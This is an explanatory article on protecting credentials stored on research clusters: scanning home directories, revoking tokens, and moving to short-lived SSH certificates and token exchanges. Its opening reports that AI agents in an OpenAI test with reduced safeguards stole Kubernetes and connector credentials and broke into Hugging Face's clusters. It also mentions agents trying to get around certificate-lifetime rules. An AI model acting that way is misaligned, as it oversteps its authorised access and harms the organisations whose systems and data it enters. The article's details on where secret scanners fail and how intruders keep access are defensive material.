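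Shorter token lifetimes would have helped less than tighter permissions in some of these steps. The agents first read a Kubernetes token at 10:10 UTC on 11 July and had the addresses of the clusters behind the connector by 22:43, about twelve and a half hours later. The tokens they obtained for the storage component were valid for 24 hours, so only a much shorter lifetime would have interrupted them, and then only until they read the next token. The other keys are harder to judge because, as GitGuardian points out, the disclosures do not include their age or the permissions Hugging Face intended them to have.

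The known loss of customer content was limited to five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, but Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch. When long-lived keys are kept together and shared between systems, it is very difficult to prove that an intruder did not take a particular one.

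When OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July for help revoking the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already revoked them. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face also advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which for researchers included any token saved on a cluster.

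### How far the case applies to research clusters

The published reports place the stolen keys on Hugging Face's production servers, in environment variables, pods and Kubernetes secret objects. None of them mentions a key from a researcher's home directory or a university cluster. The agents also found publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on other services and used them.

Some steps of the intrusion have no equivalent on a typical Slurm cluster. Its jobs do not receive a Kubernetes token, and a university that owns its machines normally has no cloud metadata service. A lab that rents its cluster from a cloud provider may have both. The connector credential has the closest parallel, because a researcher who helps run a lab's Kubernetes cluster may well have an administrator's login in .kube/config. Anyone who copied that file could take over the lab's cluster much as the agents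 took over Hugging Face's.

The case does not show how often keys leak from clusters or how often AI agents will steal them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against deriving a rate from one unusual test of very capable models with reduced safeguards.

### Keys that a cloud provider holds

Researchers who rent machines depend on the provider to protect some of their keys. Nvidia told customers of Brev, its cloud platform for developers, that an intruder may have obtained the SSH keys that Brev had set up for their machines. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reported on 2 November 2026 that the unauthorised activity lasted from 4 to 20 October. Nvidia found no evidence of misuse and replaced the keys on customers' machines. It could do this because it managed the keys itself, whereas RIKEN had to ask the owners of 430 keys to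 revoke them elsewhere. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026), Nvidia has not published how the intruder got in or how far the breach extended. If someone used a stolen key, replacing it would not protect any tokens or cloud keys that the customer had saved on the machine.

Zeabur, a smaller platform that runs customers' applications, had a worse breach the same month. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an attacker used the company's own leaked credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach in August but missed its administrator tokens, which never expired and had not changed since January 2024.

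## Finding and revoking keys stored on a cluster

Zeabur replaced most of its credentials after a breach but overlooked a few. That mistake is even easier to make on a cluster, where hundreds of researchers may have saved keys in their home directories without telling anyone. Operators can search for these keys, but they can't revoke most of them, and university policy may limit the search.

### What operators can check

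File modes are the easiest thing to check. A short program can check the usual places, such as the Hugging Face token file, .netrc and .aws/credentials, and list every file that other users can read, without opening any of them. This finds tokens saved by a badly written tool, but rarely an exposed SSH private key, because OpenSSH won't use a private key file that other users can read.

Operators disagree about what to do with the results. Tenable's *6.2.11 Ensure users' home directories permissions are 750 or more restrictive* advises them to report loose permissions instead of changing them unannounced. Livermore Computing (2020), which runs supercomputers at an American national laboratory, enforces its rules by keeping home directories closed to everyone but their owners. Researchers there must apply for an exemption to open certain other directories to all users. CERN's *Protecting your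 files on the AFS file system* (2011) reports that users had exposed passwords and private SSH keys, and that in April 2010 all departments agreed to stricter protection for every user folder.

Strict default permissions may protect files better than reminders do. *A distributed file system for a wide-area high performance computing infrastructure* (2010) describes a Texas cluster with a default umask of 077, where only one of 1,964 users had given their group read and write access to their directory in temporary storage.

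A program can find private keys that have no passphrase by trying to open each key file with an empty one. Lafayette's *Monitoring HPC Systems Against Compromised SSH* describes such a check at the University of Melbourne, which covered more than 3,000 accounts in under 1.5 seconds. Operators can also monitor the folders to catch a new unprotected key as soon as it appears. The check can't tell whether a passphrase is strong, and it covers only the files it is set to look for. Velociraptor, a forensic tool with a similar function, looks by default for two older key names and files ending in .pem, so it would miss a key called id_ed25519, the default name in current versions of OpenSSH.

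### How a scanner recognises a token

Tokens in notebooks, scripts and session logs have no fixed location, so operators need a secret scanner to find them, which compares every line of text with a list of patterns. RedHunt Labs' *HuggingFace User Access Token* gives the pattern for Hugging Face as "hf_" followed by at least 20 letters or digits. GitHub's tokens also have distinctive prefixes. To find keys without a distinctive prefix, some scanners flag any long string that looks random.

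TruffleHog, the scanner used in the search of public datasets, detects more than 800 types of secret and can test each one by trying to log in with it.

Without that test, about half the alarms may be false. *IssueGuard* (2026) compared scanners on text from GitHub issue reports. TruffleHog found 94% of the real secrets, but only 55% of its alarms were correct. Gitleaks found 90%, and 49% of its alarms were correct. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular code repositories. Many false alarms are placeholders, such as dummy keys in documentation. Home directories could produce even more false alarms because the software packages researchers install there often include made-up keys for testing.

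A language model can use the text around a suspicious string to filter out false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score (a combined measure of missed secrets and false alarms) of 0.985 for a model with 8 billion parameters. A model that size can run on the cluster, so operators wouldn't have to send users' files to an outside company. But half of the 3,000 test samples were real secrets, and the share in a home directory is probably much lower. If only 100 of 10,000 suspicious strings were real secrets, and the model misclassified 1.5% of both the real secrets and the other strings, it would find 98 or 99 of the secrets but also raise about 150 false alarms.

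Scanners also miss real tokens, sometimes because of the character that follows the token. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested three scanners by placing made-up credentials in different surroundings. In one scanner, which Mishra had written, some patterns required the token to end at a "word boundary", a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no such boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so these patterns fail when a token ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows. About one in 64 keys for the email service SendGrid ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed all of those. This flaw doesn't affect Hugging Face tokens if they contain only letters and digits after the prefix, as RedHunt Labs' pattern implies.

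Gitleaks had a different defect. It accepted only certain characters after a token, so in some contexts it missed six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect. TruffleHog had neither defect but recognised the fewest types in Mishra's comparison.

Operators can fill some of these gaps because they know where common tools save their keys. Popular scanners have missed Weights & Biases keys, for example, but a program can find them in .netrc by looking for the service's address instead of the key's format.

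### What centres have found

The clearest published result comes from EPFL, a Swiss technical university. In spring 2026, somebody disclosed a Linux flaw that let any user of a machine become root. SCITAS, which runs EPFL's clusters, closed the login nodes, let running jobs continue and analysed its logs. Its *Partial Access Restoration* (2026) reports that staff found 193 private SSH keys in home directories that gave access to the university's own clusters. They disabled access with those keys, so the owners had to log in with a password and install a new public key. SCITAS's *Security* reports no sign of a break-in.

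SCITAS has not said how it identified the keys, but a centre can do this by comparing each private key with the public keys its own machines accept. The centre usually doesn't need the passphrase, because OpenSSH's current file format leaves the public half unencrypted. The total of 193 doesn't include keys that opened only machines elsewhere, the kind that made the Fugaku theft dangerous for other institutions. SCITAS also didn't publish how many keys had passphrases or how many home directories it searched, so nobody can calculate a rate.

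No university or national centre appears to have published results from running a secret scanner over its home directories. Lafayette reports how fast the Melbourne check ran but not how many unprotected keys it found.

Some organisations ban users from storing private keys on their machines. LCRC's *SSH Policy* tells users of clusters at Argonne, another American national laboratory, not to store private keys there. Fedora, a Linux project, announced that it would search home directories on its machines, delete any private keys and cancel the owner's public key. In the discussion beforehand, VanBuren (2011) supported the idea in *ssh private keys on our systems* but admitted having stored keys on one of those machines.

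A ban on stored keys is easier to follow if researchers don't need them. The University of Geneva first made it possible to copy data between its clusters without a stored private key. It then asked users, in *Authentication Change on Compute Nodes*, to delete the keys they had kept for this purpose.

### Whether operators may look

Administrators with root can read every file on a cluster, but they may not be allowed to. UW-Madison's *Privacy and Confidentiality* (2012) says that computing staff will not examine the files of researchers and graduate students, with a few exceptions that include files other users can already read and files staff believe are related to a system problem. Under this rule, staff could open a token file with mode 644 but would need a further reason to open a private key with mode 600.

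Georgetown University's *Guidelines for Systems and Network Administrators* requires that a senior official approve access to a user's files and that the user receive a full report afterwards. In an emergency, administrators can act without the usual written permission. The University of Iowa warns that password-protected files on a personal home drive may carry a "heightened expectation of privacy".

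Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Use of Administrative Privileges to Access User-Owned Data and Systems* is more permissive. It allows automated security scans without notifying users and lets staff check and correct user settings that may cause security problems.

There is a good case for some scanning, because one researcher's unprotected key can put other people's data at risk. But some checks are much more intrusive than others. Listing file modes reveals almost nothing about a person's work, and testing for a passphrase involves opening only key files. A secret scanner reads everything, which may include unpublished papers, patient data and private messages. Employment and privacy laws may also apply, and they vary between countries. A centre could reasonably check file modes and passphrases all the time and announce secret scans in advance.

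Testing a token is harder to justify, because it means logging in to another organisation's service as the user. Even a harmless request can reveal the user's name and the organisations they belong to, and it leaves a record that looks as if the token was stolen. In *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, Truffle Security limited its tests of leaked Amazon keys to read-only requests for account information. A cluster operator can ask the owner instead. The message should give the file and the type of credential but not the secret, because scan results that include secrets would be another collection of keys worth stealing.

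### Cancelling somebody else's token

Anyone who finds a Hugging Face token can revoke it without testing it first. The finder sends the token to a web address that requires no login, and if the token is valid, it immediately stops working everywhere. Hugging Face then emails the owner, who has to create a new one. The service returns the same response whether or not the token exists, so nobody can use it to find out which tokens are valid. Operators can send several tokens at once, but they won't learn how many were valid.

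Letting strangers cancel tokens adds little risk, because they need the whole token to do it and anyone who has that can already do worse. A well-meaning operator could do more harm by cancelling every token found in a scan and stopping hundreds of training jobs. A token in a closed home directory hasn't leaked just because an administrator found it. Immediate cancellation makes sense if other users could read the file or an intruder had root.

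In 2025, GitHub introduced a similar service for revoking exposed personal access tokens (GitHub, *Credential Revocation API to revoke exposed PATs is now generally available*, 2025). It later extended the service to tokens that belong to connected applications (GitHub, 2026). The service accepts up to 1,000 tokens per request and 60 requests an hour, and GitHub cannot reactivate a revoked token (GitHub, *Revocation*).

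When AWS, Amazon's cloud division, detects a leaked key in public, it leaves the key working but attaches a "quarantine" policy that blocks certain actions. AWS says this reduces the risk without disrupting the customer's work.

| | Hugging Face | GitHub | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | Anyone who has the token | Anyone who has the token | AWS, when it detects public exposure |
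| What happens to the credential | It stops working | It stops working | It still works, with some actions blocked |
| How the owner finds out | Email | Email and an entry in the audit log | Email, a dashboard notice and a support case |
| What the owner still has to do | Create a new token | Create a new token | Delete the key and replace it |

In Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, AWS quarantined a key 67 seconds after the author published it on GitHub. Someone started using the key 13 seconds later.

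This approach is weak because it relies on the owner to revoke the key. In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. AWS had quarantined 929 of them, at least 112 of those three or more years earlier. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* cites the cloud economist Corey Quinn, who concluded from reading the quarantine policy that a quarantined key can still run commands on the owner's machines and delete the account's audit log. No one has demonstrated such an attack, but AWS says the policy is mainly meant to limit fraudulent charges, so owners shouldn't rely on it to protect their data.

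AWS may also never learn of a key that a thief copied from a home directory, because the thief has no reason to publish it.

### Public keys on forgotten machines

An SSH key can be revoked in one place only if every machine that accepts it gets its list of public keys from the same source. Fedora could revoke keys this way because it kept its users' public keys in a central account system. Most researchers have copied their public keys to each machine separately, often over many years.

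Forgotten public keys can let people log in long after everyone thinks their access has ended. DShield's *authorized key lime pie* describes a community college where remote logins to student accounts continued after staff had reset the passwords and erased the home directories. Some accounts still had authorized_keys files, a few dating from 2011, and nobody knew who held the matching private keys.

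A French laboratory suffered more serious damage. LCG France (2025) reports that an intruder got in with a former user's SSH key, which still gave access to one research group's machine. The intruder gained root there and found more keys, including one that worked on most of the laboratory's machines. The intrusion affected about 20 machines.

A centre can check a machine for a particular public key without logging in, because an SSH server requests a signature only if the key is already on its list. *Catch-22* used this behaviour to find more than 21,700 systems on which attackers had installed their own keys. To look for a stolen key at other institutions, a centre would need their permission, the right username and a list of machines to try.

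### A worked clean-up

This example is invented. Administrators discover that a malicious package has copied a researcher's home directory, which contained five credentials:

| Credential | What it opens | Who can revoke it | Where misuse may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH private key, no passphrase | A partner university's cluster and a lab workstation | The researcher or an administrator, on each machine | Each machine's login records |
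| Hugging Face write token | The researcher's private models and those of their lab | The researcher, or anyone who has the token | Repository history for changes; the lab's token list on a paid plan |
| Weights & Biases key | Training records and saved models | The researcher | The key's last-used date and any unfamiliar runs |
| AWS key with administrator rights | The lab's cloud account | The researcher or another account administrator | CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests |
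| GitHub token with write access | The lab's code | The researcher, or anyone who has the token | The audit log and repository history |

They should work in this order:

1. Stop the theft. The administrators lock the account, cancel its jobs and end its programs on every machine. They save the logs before deleting anything. If this takes more than a few minutes, revocation should start anyway.
2. Disable the AWS key, because it can create others. Someone then has to look for new users and keys in the cloud account, and block any temporary keys the thief has obtained.
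3. Remove the SSH public key from both machines. Their administrators also need to end open sessions and look for public keys the thief has added.
4. Cancel the GitHub token, which might give access to secrets in the lab's build system, then the Weights & Biases key and the Hugging Face token. The researcher should check the tracker for keys they don't recognise.
5. Create replacements on a clean machine, with fewer permissions where possible. None of them should go onto the cluster until the administrators have removed the malware.
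6. Check the logs from the time of the theft onwards, or from the installation of the package if nobody knows when the theft began.

Several people can do these steps at once. If the researcher can't be reached, the cluster's administrators can cancel the Hugging Face and GitHub tokens themselves. They can't cancel the AWS key or revoke access to the partner university's machine, which are more urgent, so it helps to know in advance whom to call.

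The logs will also contain the researcher's own activity. The scheduler's records show when their jobs ran, so a login at another time or from an unfamiliar address is worth checking. Some centres keep more detailed records. NERSC, an American supercomputing centre, tells its users that it monitors activity with a modified version of SSH, which helps staff work out what an intruder did.

Somebody may have used a key even if the log is empty. The lab may not have turned on CloudTrail, or a thief with administrator rights may have deleted its records. Downloads from Hugging Face don't appear in a repository's history, so the lab may never find out whether somebody copied its private models.

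## Replacing stored keys with short-lived ones

Revoking a stolen key helps only after somebody has noticed the theft. A credential that expires by itself stops working even if nobody ever notices. A simple formula gives the time for which a thief can use what they copied:

useful life = min(*E*, *R*)

A stolen credential works for the shorter of *E*, the time left until it expires, and *R*, the time from the theft until somebody revokes it.

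Suppose a thief copies a researcher's files, and the researcher finds out ten days later and immediately revokes every token and key in them. The thief can use a permanent token for the full ten days. A 24-hour key copied at a random moment works for another 12 hours on average, and 24 at most.

A key stolen at a random point in its lifetime *L* stays usable for *L*/2 on average if the owner takes at least *L* to revoke it. If the owner takes a shorter time *R*, the average is *R* − *R*²/(2*L*), which is less than *R* because some keys expire before the owner revokes them.

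| Lifetime of the key | Average useful life, revoked after ten days | Average useful life, revoked after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 10 days | 1 hour |
| 12 months | 9.9 days | 1 hour |
| One month | 8.3 days | 1 hour |
| One week | 3.5 days | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 59 minutes |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 58 minutes |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

A 12-month limit offers almost no protection when a key has just been stolen, though it does disable keys that people have forgotten. If the keys stolen from Fugaku had all been 24-hour keys, the last would have expired on 14 November, the day before RIKEN emailed its users. The intruders would still have had up to a day to use each one.

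### What a certificate adds to an SSH key

An ordinary SSH key has no expiry date, so a machine accepts it for as long as the public half stays on that machine's list of authorized keys. GÉANT, the association of European research networks, defines an SSH certificate as a public key signed by a trusted authority that also supplies verified information about the user. The certificate includes an expiry date and can carry other restrictions, according to NERSC (2019).

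A login with a certificate goes like this:

1. The researcher's software sends the certificate to the remote machine.
2. The machine checks the authority's signature, using the authority's public key.
3. It checks that the certificate is still valid and covers the account the researcher wants to use.
4. The researcher's software proves that it has the matching private key, as in an ordinary login.

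The machine needs to store only the authority's public key, so there are no copies of researchers' keys to find and remove after a theft. If the authority stops issuing certificates to someone who has left, their access ends within a day or so.

The private key is still a file on disk, and a thief who copies it together with a valid certificate can log in until the certificate expires.

### NERSC, CSCS and Isambard-AI

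NERSC, the American centre, used to let researchers log in with keys that never expired, but its *Using sshproxy* lists this practice as no longer allowed. In its *NUG Webinar* (2018), NERSC explained that stolen credentials could enable further attacks, and that it was the only major facility in its government research programme that didn't yet require multi-factor authentication.

NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* describes the replacement, a service called sshproxy:

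1. The researcher runs a small program on their own computer.
2. They type their NERSC password followed by a six-digit code from a phone app, which works only once. They can also log in through their home institution in a browser.
3. The service creates a new key pair and a certificate, and the program saves the private key, public key and certificate in the .ssh folder.
4. For the next 24 hours, the researcher can log in to NERSC without entering anything.

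Once a key expires, NERSC's machines prompt for the password and code again, without an expiry notice. Researchers with automated workflows can apply for a longer-lived key by describing the workflow, and NERSC reviews each request. Members of a shared collaboration account each log in with their own password and code, so they don't have to share one password.

NERSC also lets researchers move between its own machines without a key, which removes one reason to store a private key there. For outside sites such as GitHub, it suggests forwarding signing requests to a key agent on the researcher's laptop. This keeps the private key off the cluster, although an intruder on the cluster may still be able to misuse the agent.

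CSCS, the Swiss centre that cut off outside access during the 2020 break-ins, doesn't accept passwords over SSH. According to CSCS's *Using SSH*, researchers create a key pair once, on their own computer. Each day they run a program that opens a browser, where they log in to CSCS. The program sends the public key to be signed and gets back a certificate valid for one day, or for one minute if the researcher chooses. They then connect through an intermediate machine called Ela. Researchers can also list their certificates and revoke them by serial number, which takes effect immediately on all CSCS systems.

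CSCS offers service accounts for automated work. Each account has an API key, which a script exchanges for a token and then for a certificate that lasts one minute. The script needs a new certificate for every command. A thief who copies the API key can keep obtaining certificates until somebody replaces the key. Service accounts help mainly because the thief gets into an account created for automation instead of the researcher's own.

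Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 graphics processors, also signs researchers' existing keys. The researcher runs a program called Clifton and approves the request in a browser, or on a phone by scanning a code. According to *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024), an identity service then checks the login with the researcher's university, and a project database confirms which projects they may use. The certificate authority signs the public key and writes the researcher's matching accounts, one for each project, into the certificate.

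Researchers therefore need to still have a working university login to get each new certificate. With this check, the former user's key that let an intruder into a French laboratory would have stopped working.

BriCS, the centre that runs Isambard-AI, says in *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* that the certificates last 12 hours, and it directs long-running work to the Slurm scheduler. But its *Frequently Asked Questions* tells researchers who want to copy files between two projects to run Clifton inside their account on the cluster. That puts a private key and a certificate valid for up to 12 hours back in a home directory.

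| | NERSC | CSCS | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual lifetime | 24 hours | One day | 12 hours |
| Private key | A new one each time, created by NERSC | Created once by the researcher | The researcher's existing key |
| Left on the researcher's disk | Private key, public key, certificate | The same | The same |
| Automated work | Longer-lived keys after review | Service accounts with a stored API key | Slurm jobs |

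The second row involves a trade-off. CSCS is phasing out its option to create keys on its servers because the private key then has to travel over the network. But if a researcher has the same key signed every day, a thief who stole the private key earlier can use it again after getting a copy of a current certificate. Certificates aren't secret, and the researcher's software sends one to every machine it logs in to. At NERSC, a stolen private key doesn't match the next day's certificate. Creating a new key pair each day on the researcher's own computer would avoid both problems.

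Other centres have chosen different lifetimes. CSC requires 24-hour certificates on Roihu, a Finnish supercomputer (*SSH keys*). On the University of Cambridge's mathematics cluster, certificates last a month, but the plan is to shorten this gradually to a week at most. RWTH Aachen, a German university, still uses ordinary keys, which expire after 12 months, together with a password and second factor. After logging in with all three, a researcher can log in again with the key alone, apparently for ten hours.

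### Browser logins and refresh tokens

SSH certificates protect logins to a cluster, but not the tokens that researchers keep there for other services. Isambard-AI's operators advise researchers to log in to Hugging Face from the cluster. Hugging Face limits anonymous downloads by network address, and a login gives each researcher their own allowance.

Hugging Face's login command now uses a browser by default. It prints a web address and a short code, and the researcher opens the address on any device, enters the code and approves the request. The command then saves an access token that expires after a while, but the library renews it for as long as the researcher keeps using it.

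Programs that renew a login without involving its owner, as coding agents do, usually store a refresh token. A thief who copies the whole folder gets the refresh token too, so *E* in the formula becomes that token's lifetime, which may grow with each use. In the ten-day example, the stolen login could be useful for all ten days, as a permanent token would be.

The browser login is still an improvement on a pasted token. If only the access token leaks, for example in a notebook's output, it soon stops working. An unused login also lapses, so a student who leaves the lab is less likely to leave a working token behind. Neither kind of expiry helps much against somebody who copies an active researcher's entire home directory.

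The same reasoning applies to any stored credential that can obtain others, including the API key at CSCS. Both its own lifetime and the lifetimes of the credentials it obtains matter, because the last one obtained may still be valid after the stored credential expires.

### Publishing to Hugging Face without a stored token

Hugging Face has a stricter alternative for automated pipelines, which it announced on 8 June 2026 in Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). The pipeline stores no Hugging Face token and no refresh token. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* explains the exchange:

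1. The service that runs the pipeline, such as GitHub, gives the job a signed identity token that describes it: which code repository it came from, which branch and which workflow.
2. The job sends this token to Hugging Face and names the model repository it wants to change.
3. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the description with rules that the model's owner has set. Every value must match exactly.
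4. If everything matches, Hugging Face returns a token that lasts one hour and can change only that repository.

Since version 1.19.0, Hugging Face's library has handled the exchange automatically on GitHub. It keeps the one-hour token on disk and gets another when needed. Other services have to supply the identity token.

There is also a read-only version tied to a person's account. It can download gated models the person can access, but not private ones. A job that needs a lab's unreleased model would therefore have to use the other version, whose token can also overwrite the model.

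A thief who steals the one-hour token has, on average, half an hour to use it. A thief who steals the identity token can exchange it for new tokens until the identity token expires, as PyPI's *Security model* warns about its own similar system. The October attack on LiteLLM showed why PyPI advises treating the right to start such a pipeline as seriously as a stored token.

### Temporary keys in Amazon's cloud

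Amazon's cloud, AWS, has offered short-lived keys for years. A researcher or program takes on a role, which is a set of permissions, and AWS returns a temporary key with an extra part called a session token. These keys last an hour by default, and up to 12 hours if the role allows it. AWS can also accept an identity token from an outside service, much as Hugging Face does.

A researcher who logs in through a browser with AWS's sign-in service for organisations gets temporary keys too. But the command-line tool saves the login in the .aws folder, often with a refresh token. That login can last for days, even if the keys expire in an hour.

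Nobody can delete a single temporary key. An administrator can block every session of a role that began before a certain time, but this also interrupts the lab's own jobs. If the role has administrator rights, a thief needs only a minute or two to create a permanent key.

### Jobs that run longer than the credential

An SSH certificate is for logging in, and once a job is in the scheduler's queue, it runs whether or not the certificate has expired. Researchers' most natural objection, that a training run can last for days, is therefore mostly a misunderstanding in the case of SSH certificates.

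Short-lived tokens can be hard to use in jobs that contact other services. Suppose a job waits in the queue for three days, then trains for ten days and copies a checkpoint to cloud storage every few hours. A one-hour token obtained at submission would expire almost three days before the job started. The run itself would need about 240 such tokens in a row, with nobody there to approve them. Researchers at MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, have the same problem with the lab's login tickets, which expire, so they need special tools for long jobs.

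Many jobs can avoid needing a valid key during the run by working offline, which Weights & Biases allows for measurements. The researcher can also download the model in advance and upload the checkpoints afterwards, but until then the checkpoints exist only on the cluster. Splitting the run into shorter jobs, which Isambard-AI's 24-hour limit requires anyway, doesn't by itself solve the problem of expiring keys, because the next job may start at three in the morning, when the researcher isn't awake to renew the key.

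A better solution is for the cluster to issue each job its own credential. The scheduler tracks whose job is running and when it ends, so a service beside it could give the job a fresh identity token every hour and stop when the job finishes. PegasusAI Studio does part of this by writing a new identity token for each session. Hugging Face accepts identity tokens from any provider that follows the standard, including an organisation's own, so a university could in principle connect its cluster to the exchange described above. Any credentials left in the home directory would then be of little use to an attacker after the job ended. The service's signing key would still be very valuable to an attacker, as was the one stolen from Hugging Face in July 2026. Each outside service would also have to agree to trust the cluster's key.

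Where short-lived keys aren't possible, the usual compromise is a long-lived credential with very little access, such as a Hugging Face token that can read only one model. NERSC reviews requests for exceptions, which keeps their number small and leaves a record of who has one. It is better if each exception also has an end date.

Some jobs still have no good alternative to a stored key. If a job has to report to a service for ten days, the service accepts only long-lived keys, and the cluster can't issue job credentials, then a working key has to be stored where the job can read it.

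### Machines without a browser

A login node has no screen for a browser, but this is no longer much of an obstacle. Hugging Face's short code works on any device, CSCS has a similar option, and NERSC's program needs only a password and a code. However, with short codes, an attacker can trick someone into approving the attacker's login. Hugging Face's command can also run inside a coding agent, which passes the code on to the user. People who approve such requests several times a day may stop reading them.

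Short-lived keys are harder to use on compute nodes, because nobody is there to approve requests for them. If the nodes have no internet access, a job can't contact the issuing service, but it couldn't use a stored token for an outside service either.

### Shortcuts around repeated logins

Researchers who find daily logins tiresome will look for ways to avoid them, some worse than others. The University of Sheffield's *Tips for working with MFA* suggests reusing an open connection, which saves a login without storing anything new.

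BriCS bans sessions that stay on the login node after the researcher disconnects, because they would keep an authenticated connection open indefinitely. It may end such sessions without warning. Its rules also forbid attempts to get around the 12-hour certificates, "including by AI agents". An agent told to keep a job going overnight might well try to get around them.

A riskier shortcut is to store everything needed for a new login. *sshproxy-rust Documentation* describes an independent program for NERSC users that keeps both the password and the secret that generates the one-time codes in the computer's credential store. This is safer than a plain text file, but anyone who extracts both secrets from that one computer has both login factors and can obtain a new 24-hour key every day until the researcher replaces the secrets.

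NERSC's advice is not entirely consistent. NERSC encourages researchers to keep the code generator on a different machine from the one they connect with. But it also lists desktop password managers that can hold both the password and the code generator, and mentions as a bonus that a Mac can fill in the password and code automatically.

A key's lifetime affects how tempting these shortcuts are. Someone who works an eight-hour day has to log in once a day whether the key lasts 24 hours or 12, so the shorter limit halves the average time a thief can use a stolen key, with almost no extra inconvenience. A one-hour key would require about eight logins a day. Very short lifetimes make sense mainly for programs that can renew their own credentials safely.

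### Theft while the credential still works

A twelve-hour key gives an automated attack plenty of time. The March LiteLLM malware immediately used any Amazon keys it found, so even a one-hour key would probably have worked for the attacker.

An intruder may also keep access after the key expires. An SSH connection that is already open normally continues, as CSCS points out for its one-minute certificates. The intruder could also leave a job in the queue, or add their own public key on a machine that still accepts ordinary ones. For such cases, Isambard-AI was designed with what Alam and colleagues call a kill switch, which people outside the team can use to cut off one user or, in an extreme case, everyone. Restricting a credential to certain network addresses also helps, and would have hindered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

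Short-lived keys help least against malware that stays in the researcher's account and keeps stealing, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. Each renewal gives the malware a new key to steal, so the thief keeps access until somebody removes the malware.

### Evidence from centres that have changed

Most of the evidence about the burden on users comes from the centres themselves. NERSC expected resistance, and one of its 2018 slides showed an imaginary user complaining that the change would wreck their progress. *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure* later called the deployment a success and said the difficult challenges had been largely social, not technical. It also said sshproxy had reduced the burden on both users and staff.

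In September 2024, 45 trainees at a conference workshop logged in to Isambard-AI and ran notebooks at the same time. Alam and colleagues report that people liked the process, apart from some who knew only traditional clusters. The trainees used notebooks in a browser, so the workshop provides little evidence of how researchers feel after months of renewing SSH certificates.

Neither account measures whether the change prevented any thefts. A single centre could not find out by counting break-ins before and after, because serious ones are usually years apart. Stored keys are easier to count. A centre could search its home directories, as EPFL did, and compare the results from before and after it introduced certificates. This would at least show whether researchers had stopped leaving usable keys there.
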